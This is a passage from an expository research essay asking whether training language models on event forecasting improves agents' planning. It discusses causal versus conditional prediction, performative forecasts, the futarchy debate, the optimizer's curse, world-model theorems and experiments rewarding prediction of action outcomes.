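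Bai then gave the models the third factor, including its future values. Ordinary regression can use this information to remove the difference completely, but the difference shrank by only about 40% in one model and barely changed in the other three. In two of the models, Bai could read the true effect from the internal activity fairly accurately, so the information was present but the forecasts did not use it. A short round of extra training on synthetic histories that included interventions cut the difference by 52 to 61% and made ordinary forecasts only 1 to 3% less accurate. These models see only numbers, whereas a language model may also read why someone acted. Still, the results suggest that a good forecaster won't necessarily use a clue just because it is available.

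### Actions with no track record

Even a complete record of the servers' states can lack information about the action someone is considering. If the operators had restarted every failing server, the log would have no cases of a failing server left alone, and nobody could learn the 80% from it. The actual log has only 20 such cases, so the estimate would be unreliable. The engineer's option of moving everything to a larger machine may never have come up before.

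For actions like these, an agent has to work out the result from how the parts of the system behave. Madapathi tested how much this helps in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another. Several predictive models learned from 10,000 steps in which random interventions changed one variable at a time. One model learned a separate rule for each variable, along with which other variables affect it. Each of the others learned a single mapping from the current state and action to the next state. A planner then used each model's predictions to reject actions expected to lead to an unsafe state.

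Madapathi scored the planners on excess safety violations, where 0 matched a planner that used the true system and 1 matched a planner that predicted no change. In the 10-variable systems, the model with separate rules scored 0.25 on familiar single-variable actions, against 0.31 for the best alternative, a difference within the noise. On actions that changed two variables at once, which were absent from training, it scored 0.18 against 0.28. It could combine two rules it had learned separately. This advantage depended on using the right variables. When the model had to construct its own internal variables, it did worse than the alternatives.

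Event forecasting might teach a language model many such rules, for example how suppliers respond to a price cap. The experiment does not test this, because its systems were small and its training data consisted of interventions. But it suggests that a model that learned only which events tend to occur together would struggle most with new actions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast often affects the event it predicts, because people act on the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls such forecasts performative and gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

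Suppose a borrower defaults 10% of the time at the normal rate and 30% of the time at the high rate, and the bank charges the high rate whenever its forecast is above 20%. If the bank forecasts 10%, it charges the normal rate and the forecast is right. If it forecasts 30%, it charges the high rate and the forecast is also right. Each forecast is accurate if the bank acts on it, so calibration can't help the bank choose between them. A bank that starts at 30% will keep seeing 30% of these loans default, so updating the model on new data won't change its forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can even settle on the worst available forecasts.

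Sometimes no forecast can also remain accurate once people act on it. Suppose the engineer's team calls in extra staff whenever the published outage forecast is 20% or more. The risk is 40% without extra staff and 5% with them. Any forecast of 20% or more brings in the staff and cuts the risk to 5%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 40%, so no forecast matches the resulting risk. This happens because the team's response changes suddenly at 20%. If the team responded gradually, cutting the risk by one percentage point for every two points of forecast risk, a forecast of about 27% would be accurate.

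A forecaster could hide the problem by publishing 19% in three randomly chosen weeks out of seven and 20% in the other four. Outages would then happen in 20% of weeks, so the forecasts would look well calibrated when grouped together. They would still be useless, because the real risk would be 40% in the weeks with a 19% forecast and 5% in the weeks with a 20% forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts always exist even when forecasts affect outcomes, but that they may explain none of the variation in what happens.

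*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a better solution, which is to give a separate forecast for each response, here 40% without extra staff and 5% with them. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the team decides. But making them requires predicting what an action will do, so the forecaster needs the same causal knowledge as the engineer with her restarts.

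Event forecasting gives a model little practice at predicting the effects of acting, because its forecasts don't affect the outcomes in training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues did not test what happens when forecasts influence events. Keeping forecasts from influencing events also makes scores a more reliable measure of predictive skill. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that a forecaster with influence over events can do well by learning to predict them or by steering them. For example, an engineer who forecasts an outage can make the forecast correct by causing the outage.

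### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

People have also long argued about whether forecasts from prediction markets can guide decisions. In a conditional market, bets count only if a stated event happens; otherwise they are refunded. A board considering dismissing its chief executive could open one market on the company's share price if he goes and another on the price if he stays, then choose the option with the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed running governments this way, a system he calls futarchy.

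The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that such prices give $P(A \mid B)$, but the board needs $P(A \mid do(B))$. Suppose traders think that Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and might damage the company to hurt him. If she fired him, traders would take this as evidence that the rumour was true. They would therefore expect a lower share price after a dismissal, although the dismissal itself would raise it. The rumour has the same role here as the failing server in the earlier example.

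Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision does not solve this. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. When the market closes, someone flips whichever coin has the higher price, and each contract on that coin pays 1 dollar for heads. Traders will learn which way coin B lands shortly before the close. Someone who pays 90 cents for a coin B contract before then has a 59% chance of a 10-cent profit. If coin B always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. Buying coin B is therefore worthwhile at any price below a dollar, even though coin A is more likely to land heads. When a user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, traders pushed coin B to about 90%.

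Dynomight offers a proof that changing the payouts can't fix this in general. Traders earn or lose money only in cases where the decision goes ahead. Two people who agree about those cases but disagree about what would have happened if it had gone ahead in the others will value the contract equally, so the price can't reflect their disagreement.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are badly biased, but replies that this bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone uses that information to decide. Organisers can avoid this by announcing the time of the decision and letting insiders trade, so that the price reflects what the decision-makers know. If the timing is uncertain, they can open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting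 about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise have approved, a small-scale version of the engineer's coin flip.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even when the market decides and nobody has inside information. Its example is a proposed half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square that would do slightly more harm than good. Traders may reason that the market would approve such a waste only if most people were confident about the economy. Contracts that pay out after approval then become bets on a strong economy, so their price rises and the market approves the bull. The state of the economy is the hidden common cause, and the traders' shared expectation links it to the decision.

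The same essay argues that random decisions help less than Hanson hopes. Deciding 5% of cases at random removes only 5% of the link between approval and the economy. Organisers could instead settle bets only in the randomly decided cases. Prices would then reflect causal effects, but manipulating them would become cheap. If 1% of markets settle and officials follow the prices 80% of the time, a company seeking a contract could profitably risk about 160 times the contract's value to push up its own price.

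Decision markets use forecasts to choose between options. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasts, but a rule that gives every option some chance can restore the reward for honesty. Under such a rule, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, and making this very rare causes large swings in the payouts.

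Evidence from real decisions is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford let employees bet on how much customers would like possible car features. Bets counted only if the company tested the feature. Features with low and middling prices were much less popular than traders had expected. The bronze bull essay suggests that traders took the decision to test a feature as a sign that managers knew something good about it. But Ford changed the rules partway through and may have refunded some of the bets, so the cause is unclear. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, compares the coin market to gerrymandering, an abuse that any system of government has to guard against rather than a reason to give up on the system.

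Dynomight is right that a conditional price need not equal a causal effect, and Hanson largely agrees, but they disagree about how often the gap is large enough to matter. Hanson's safeguards depend on controlling who trades and when the decision happens. A language model that learns from the news has no such control. The news reports the choices of ministers, generals and executives, who often know things that reporters don't, so the model is in much the same position as someone reading the plain restart log.

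### Learning from other people's decisions

The best argument that learning to forecast helps agents predict the results of their own actions is that many forecasting questions are about the consequences of decisions. Examples are whether inflation will fall below 3% within a year of an interest-rate rise, and whether a ceasefire will hold after the peacekeepers leave. To answer them well, a forecaster may have to learn what such decisions do.

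If a new manager bans restarts in the restart example, the forecaster who learned from the old log will still give a 7% chance of an outage for a server left alone, but 20% of those servers will now have outages. Her average Brier score will be 0.177, which is worse than the 0.160 of someone who knows what restarts do. If the training questions include enough changes in who decides and why, a forecaster with causal knowledge will score better than one who has memorised associations. There is a theorem that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. News archives contain changes of government and policy, but it is unclear whether they contain enough.

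Language models also have a source of causal knowledge that the server log lacks. Their training text includes reports of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and the reasons people gave for their decisions, so a model can learn from a medical trial without running one. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that models trained on fixed collections of text learn $P(Y \mid X)$ and not $P(Y \mid do(X))$. The paper accepts that a world model trained only on passive records can pick up false causes too, so the training data matter more than the type of model.

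Some evidence suggests that language models have learned a good deal this way. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the effects. The results came out after the models' training data ended. Across 3,068 predictions based on 39 papers, the models' uncertainty ranges contained the true result about as often as they should, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. This is evidence that the models' uncertainty about interventions was sensible, but a model with good uncertainty ranges may still be unable to tell which of several treatments works best. The models were also predicting the effects of other people's interventions, not their own.

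*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models on interventions more directly, using the strategy game Freeciv. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later events, such as whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount. Because the game is a simulation, the researchers can copy it, change one thing and play on from there. One change switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. For both changes, they report that all nine models gained slightly on average from taking the change into account, by between 0.013 and 0.062.

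The models were still very unreliable. In a control test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the questions mentioned a condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts worse. On the questions about the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Newer models may do better, and the researchers call these tests demonstrations rather than a full benchmark.

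Across 30 models, those that forecast real events better also tended to forecast the unmodified games better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Lee, Merrill and Karger do not report the same correlation for the modified games, which would be more informative about acting. They plan to release questions about $P(Y \mid X)$, where the condition arises naturally during play. Researchers could then test whether a model gives the same answer when a civilisation chooses to become a republic as when someone forces it to. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) explains that researchers use simulations to test forecasts of an action's effects because scoring them requires the outcome under conditions that someone chose, and real data seldom include that outcome.

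## What does planning need from a predictive model?

Even after the engineer has dealt with the misleading restart log and is predicting what her own actions would cause, her predictions can be accurate on average and still lead her to the wrong repair. An event forecaster scores well by being close to the truth over many questions, but a planner has to pick the best of several options, often by looking many steps ahead, and an error that barely affects the average can make it pick the wrong one. So the third link in the chain, from better action-outcome predictions to better choices among plans, can fail even when the first two hold.

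### The planning loop

Written out in full, an agent's loop of predicting, acting and replanning has five steps:

1. It proposes several candidate plans, each a sequence of actions.
2. It uses the world model to predict where each plan would lead.
3. It scores the predicted results against its goal.
4. It takes the first action of the best-scoring plan.
5. It observes what happened and starts again from there.

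If the engineer can try any of three repairs at each of four stages, a computer can check all $3^4 = 81$ possible plans. Each extra stage triples that number, so longer plans need a shortcut. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common shortcut for simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws 300 more that resemble those 30, and repeats.

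Model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to improve its actions, is an old idea. In Dyna (1991), Richard Sutton had an agent learn such a model and then practise on experience the model simulated. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games by searching ahead with a model it had learned.

Because a search can't look ahead forever, game-playing programs such as MuZero stop after a number of moves and estimate how good the position is, for example by the chance of winning from there. That estimate resembles an event forecast, since both give the probability of a distant outcome based on a description of the situation. Practice at forecasting could therefore help an agent evaluate positions, even if it didn't help the agent predict what each action does. The resemblance is only partial, because the chance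 of winning depends on how well the agent itself will play from that point on.

### Long plans multiply small errors

Suppose moving the payment service to a larger machine takes 20 steps, and the engineer predicts the result of each step correctly 95% of the time. If her errors are independent, she predicts all 20 results correctly with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The same arithmetic applies to carrying out the steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. The agent's chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

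More generally, if each step goes right with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ at a length of

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For an even chance of success, this gives a plan of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement, of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible plan ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that seemingly small gains in accuracy can be very valuable to agents. If a model is already accurate enough, learning a little more about what its actions do could make it a much better planner.

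Replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions. If the engineer checks the real machine after each step, her next prediction starts from its true state, and an earlier error does no further harm unless it led her to do something she can't undo. But she still has to choose each step by its distant consequences, and predicting those takes a long series of guesses.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, and can do better or worse than it predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a "useful null model" and not as a confirmed law. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model solved 22%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in a wrong idea.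 But the ten models together solved 76% of short tasks and 51% of long ones, while the same calculation predicts about 34% for the long ones.

Other measurements support the idea that one error makes the next more likely. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, although later steps may also be harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an older GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. An agent would gain a lot from noticing its mistakes quickly, and the habit of revising a forecast when new evidence arrives might help it do so.

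Event forecasting gives little practice at chaining predictions. A forecaster who estimates the chance that a bill will pass by June gives one number, and never has to predict what will happen in April and then use that to predict May. Even accurate single-step predictions may not be enough for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model that guides an agent between two rooms. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. However, the comparison covered only three versions, and they also differed in how much recent history they used, which may explain the result.

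### The best-looking plan usually disappoints

Suppose the engineer has ten plans, and each would succeed 50% of the time. She doesn't know this, and her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If she picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 65% on average, but the plan will still have only a 50% chance of success.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when each estimate is unbiased, that is, neither too high nor too low on average. When the options are equally good, the disappointment grows with their number. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. These figures are from their article, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's (2019) *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

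The winning plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best, and the best plan's true value is at least as high as the winner's. So the difference between estimate and true value is at least as large for the winner as for the best plan. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference is zero on average for the best plan, so it is zero or more on average for the winner.

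The curse weakens when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three plans succeed 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and the errors are again 10 points, the engineer picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates the success rate of the plan she picks by 5.4 points on average. The original article gave the equivalent of 2.2 points because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed it.

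Errors that all the plans share do less harm. If every plan depends on copying the same database and the engineer is too optimistic about the copying, all her estimates are too high together. Their order stays the same, so the top plan doesn't rank first by luck.

The remedy is to treat a high estimate with suspicion and move it towards what is typical for plans of that kind. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true success rates of the engineer's plans usually vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as that of her errors. Then she should believe only half of any difference from 50%:

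$$50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 10^2} \times (65 - 50) = 57.5.$$

If all plans were equally good, the fraction would be zero and she should believe 50%, whatever her estimate.

This correction is a form of calibration, which seems to be the skill that forecasting practice improves most reliably. The engineer's raw estimates were unbiased but badly calibrated, since the plans she rated at 65% succeeded only half the time. A well-calibrated forecaster would already have lowered those ratings towards 50%. Forecasting practice might therefore help an agent lower its estimate for the plan it rates highest.

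This correction would often leave the engineer's choice of plan unchanged, though, because halving every plan's distance from 50% doesn't change their order. It matters when she compares her plan with an option she knows better. If the software's supplier fixes such faults 60% of the time, she would try her own plan first when its forecast is 65%, but phone the supplier once the correction lowers that to 57.5%.

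Prediction errors also matter more in planning than in answering a list of forecasting questions, because a planner searches for plans that the model rates highly. Among hundreds of nearly equal candidates, the top-rated plan is likely to be one that the model overrates. Lu and colleagues tested this by running every candidate in a simulator to find its true result. Having more candidates kept improving the planner's choices when it chose by the true results, but the improvement soon levelled off when it chose by the model's predictions.

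Combining three copies of the model that had trained separately, and so made different mistakes, led to better choices. On the block-pushing task, the success rate rose from 89.6% with one copy to 92.0% with three. One copy searching three times as many candidates succeeded only 89.3% of the time, so the small gain came from reducing errors, not from searching more.

### Better scores and worse choices

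Prediction error can fall while the choice of plan gets worse. Suppose undoing the software release would work 62% of the time and moving to a larger machine would work 58% of the time. The engineer asks two colleagues how likely each option is to work.

| | Undo the release | Larger machine | Expected Brier score | Plan that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 62% | 58% | | |
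| First colleague | 60% | 61% | 0.240 | Larger machine |
| Second colleague | 80% | 50% | 0.259 | Undo the release |

The first colleague is never more than 3 points off and has the better Brier score, but picks the worse plan. The second picks the better plan despite being off by 18 points on one plan and 8 on the other, because the choice depends only on which plan gets the higher estimate.

Accuracy does limit how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. If none of a forecaster's predictions is off by more than $e$, the plan that looks best can be at most $2e$ worse. With the first colleague's predictions, the engineer's choice could be at most 6 points worse than the best option, and it is actually 4 points worse. But this guarantee holds only if every prediction is accurate, and a Brier score is an average. A forecaster can score very well over thousands of questions and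 still be 40 points wrong about the two options an agent has to choose between.

A world model learns to predict the next state as accurately as possible, but a planner uses it to earn as much reward as possible. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this difference objective mismatch. In one test, they took a model that helped a controller balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 176. They then adjusted the last layer of the model's network to make the controller fail, while penalising any loss of accuracy on held-out data. The reward dropped to 98, and the accuracy rose slightly.

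That was sabotage, so it shows what can happen, not what usually happens. Lambert and colleagues also compared 1,000 models of the pole task and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on the situations an expert controller encounters tended to earn more reward, but accuracy over the full range of possible situations had no clear relationship with reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later research and describes the same lack of correlation as a common finding.

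Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world in which they could control which parts of it a model got wrong. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six of them matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors were all about the distractions, and 37% of the time with the model that made errors about things that mattered. Across 55 models, total error correlated weakly with success (−0.25), while error on the six important numbers correlated strongly (−0.84).

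In that experiment, Wang and colleagues knew what mattered because they had designed the world. When they tried to infer it from a trained model, they got a negative result. What matters also depends on the task. In a second version, a colour that had been a distraction determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed.

Lu and colleagues found something similar in more realistic simulations, across 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Extra training reduced prediction error in all 18 but clearly improved the choice of plan in only 7. On a task that involved moving a cube, one kind of extra training cut the error by 23%. The chosen plan then changed in 80% of cases, but only 13% of the choices got better and 16% got worse.

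They explain this by dividing the error into two parts. One part raises or lowers the predictions for all candidates together, which hardly affects a comparison, as with the engineer's optimism about copying the database. The other part can change the candidates' order. Reductions in this second part correlated more strongly with improved choices (0.82) than reductions in total error did (0.61). Making a model more accurate is therefore still a reasonable way to improve choices, but a less reliable one than it seems.

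Shared errors can still matter when they are large compared with the distance to the goal, because they have much the same effect as moving the goal. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) found that shared errors made up most of the total error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the remaining errors ranked the candidates better than correcting the shared ones, even though it left more total error. But in a separate test, in which the simulator carried out the chosen actions, correcting the shared errors worked better on two tasks.

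All these experiments used small simulated worlds, not language models, so the numbers won't carry over. The reasons for the results should still apply, and they suggest caution about event forecasting. News questions cover whatever journalists write about, so a model may raise its average score on them by getting better at predicting things that don't affect any of an agent's plans.

### Predicting only what matters

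If planning uses only some of a model's predictions, one could train the model to get only those right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning methods often work by repeatedly updating an estimate $v$ of how good each state is. For an agent that follows a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions, the update for state $s$ is

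$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right],$$

where $A$ is the action, $r$ the immediate reward, $S'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$, if they always produce the same updates.

Suppose a restart can leave the payment service healthy, slow or down, which the engineer values at 1, 0.5 and 0. The true chances are 60%, 20% and 20%, so a restart is worth $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$. A model that predicts 50%, 40% and 10% is wrong about all three, but its probabilities also give $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, so for this purpose it works as well as the true chances. Now suppose her manager cares only about avoiding an outage, so healthy and slow both count as 1. The true value becomes 0.8 and the model's becomes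 0.9, so the model is no longer good enough.

Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models remain adequate as the set of policies and functions grows, until only the true one is left. In a world with ten states and three actions, three suitable policies and ten suitable functions are enough to rule out every other model. Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the systems that work on this principle, since it learns a model for planning and doesn't try to reproduce the full game.

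An agent with one narrow job can therefore do well with an inaccurate model of the world, while an agent with many different goals needs a model that is close to accurate. This gives some support to general training in prediction. Developers who want agents that can do almost anything can't know in advance which details will matter, so broad accuracy about the results of actions becomes more valuable.

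### What acting well implies about prediction

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a rich enough set of goals must contain an accurate model of how its actions change its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an intelligent agent can react to what it senses without learning to predict anything. The proof shows that his argument does not fully hold for agents with a wide range of abilities.

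The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent has at least two actions to choose from. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change, and that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then, in the next step, another. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and telling her. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time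 and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Under these assumptions, someone who can only watch the agent's choices can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a restart that works 70% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must contain an estimate of that probability accurate to within 16 percentage points if it can handle goals of depth 20, and to within 5 points if it can handle goals of depth 200. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an estimate accurate to within 5 points if it can handle goals of depth 2,000.

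The estimate can be extracted through a series of bets. For example, suppose an agent can return a service to the same faulty state 20 times and restart it each time. Its goal can be met in either of two ways: at most $r$ of the restarts work, or more than $r$ do. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen. The agent can't influence how often a restart works, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

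If restarts work 70% of the time, the chance that at most 13 of 20 work is 39%, so a good agent bets on more than 13. The chance that at most 14 work is 58%, so the agent switches its bet when the threshold $r$ rises from 13 to 14. Dividing 14 by 20 gives 70%, the success probability, which the agent never had to state. The estimate can be slightly off if the agent is imperfect. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.3 might not switch until $r$ reaches 15, giving an estimate of 75%. Repeating this for every state and action reconstructs the whole model.

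Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. They trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth. Still, the reconstructed model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, and its error shrank at about the rate the theorem would predict.

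A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal, yet we may still be unable to learn anything about the probabilities of outcomes from its choices. This is because an agent making a single choice only needs to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely each is to work. It needs exact probabilities when it has to compare one long sequence of uncertain steps with another.

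The bound also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare results. Suppose a restart erases the queue of half-finished payments 1% of the time. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 200, the bound permits an error of about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. The agent could do well on nearly all its goals without having learned that a restart can erase the queue, though the engineer might care about that result most.

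### Changing and partly hidden environments

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model includes what causes what, as well as what follows each action. In a later paper, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

For example, suppose error messages and slow payments always appear in the same minute after a bad restart. An agent that predicts both can pursue any goal without knowing which one causes the other. But if someone then switches off the error messages, only an agent that knows this can tell whether payments will speed up. A forecaster would need the same kind of knowledge when a new manager changes the restart policy.

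Most agents don't see the whole state of their environment, and language models often choose with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to both cases. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chose between two bets by flipping a coin would do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the theorem requires much less of the agent.

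The extension is less relevant to practice because its goals refer to the true state of the environment, even when the agent can't see it, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if goals referred only to what the agent observes. An agent that can see nothing doesn't need to know how the hidden world works to do well on such goals. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (a POMDP is an environment that the agent sees only in part), instead assume that one can return the agent to an earlier situation, exactly or approximately, and test it again. An agent that is optimal on a rich set of goals must then contain a model of what it will observe. Developers can reset a coding agent's test machine, but the engineer can't reset live payments.

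### Why the theorems don't settle the question

These theorems imply that a developer who trains a broadly capable agent also trains a predictor of the results of that agent's actions, even if nobody intended it. They don't imply that training a predictor produces a capable agent. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent with an accurate model of its environment can in principle work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. But it still has to do the planning, and the model has to take actions as input.

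The theorems also concern the results of the agent's own actions, not events outside its control. An agent could run a payment service very well, with accurate probabilities for what each restart would do, while knowing nothing about elections. Event forecasting builds a world model only in a looser sense, because the model doesn't take the agent's actions as input. So even if capable agents need a world model, it doesn't follow that learning to forecast events makes agents capable. The theorems also give no reason to think that a model could turn many event forecasts into the probabilities an agent needs.

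Richens and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan or can put it into words. An experienced operator may know when to restart a server but give a poor answer when asked for the probability that a restart will work. So if a forecast means a stated probability, a capable agent needn't be good at forecasting even the results of its own actions.

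The two kinds of knowledge overlap most when an agent's environment consists largely of other people. The result of an offer in a negotiation depends on what the other side does next, and predicting that is ordinary forecasting. The board game Diplomacy, in which all players' orders take effect at the same time, is a simple case. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that when a language model simulated an agent's plans without knowing the other players' orders, the plans looked more successful than they were in the real game. Better forecasts of those orders might have narrowed the gap. Forecasting other people's actions would help little with a task like repairing a server alone.

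## Does training on the results of actions improve agents, and is better prediction the reason?

Several groups have trained language models to predict what follows an action and then measured the same models as agents. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing whether forecasting practice helps agents. They skip the first two links in the chain, because the models practise predicting the results of actions directly, and they test the last two together. The agents improve, often by a lot. But in the most carefully controlled experiment, most of the improvement remained when the models practised on wrong answers, and much of it remained when coin flips decided their rewards.

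### Rewarding accurate predictions

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, tested the most direct version of this training on two simulated jobs. In ALFWorld, a text game, the agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to countertop 1". In tau2-bench, it works in customer service, talking to a simulated customer and using software tools to look up and change accounts. The training has five steps:

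1. The untrained model plays. On ALFWorld, it attempted 2,048 practice tasks three times each, with up to 30 commands per attempt.
2. The researchers cut the attempts into single steps, each with the history so far, the action and the observation that came back. They discard most of the steps that are too easy to predict, which left 15,813 for ALFWorld.
3. The model sees the history and the action, reasons about what will happen, and writes the observation it expects.
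4. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, compares the prediction with the real observation. The prediction earns 1 if the two are close enough and 0 if not. (For replies from the software tools in tau2-bench, the researchers scored overlap in wording instead.)
5. GRPO updates the model using these rewards.

In one example, the task is to put a knife on a side table and the action is to go to a countertop. The trained model predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop holds two butter knives, two forks, a spoon, a mug and some wine bottles, among other things. The model can't predict exactly what is there, but it predicts plausible objects for a countertop. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes a chore.

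This training raised the share of ALFWorld tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed from 13.0% to 32.6%. On tau2-bench, Qwen3-8B improved from 31.9% to 38.8%. The usual method, reinforcement learning with a reward for completing tasks, did much better on ALFWorld (81.0%) and about the same on tau2-bench (38.0%). Prediction training followed by the usual method did best, with 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on tau2-bench.

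The predictions improved too. Two people judged them without knowing which model had written each one. On ALFWorld, they judged 11% correct before training and 67% afterwards. On tau2-bench, the share rose from 13% to 61%.

The models' predictions and performance improved together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. To check, the team trained copies of the models on the same data for the same length of time, but rewarded them only for producing well-formed output. These copies scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on tau2-bench, hardly better than with no training, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the gains came from learning to predict. They also trained a model to reproduce the next observation word for word, without reasoning first. Its ALFWorld score fell to 2.8%, so some kinds of prediction practice can make an agent worse.

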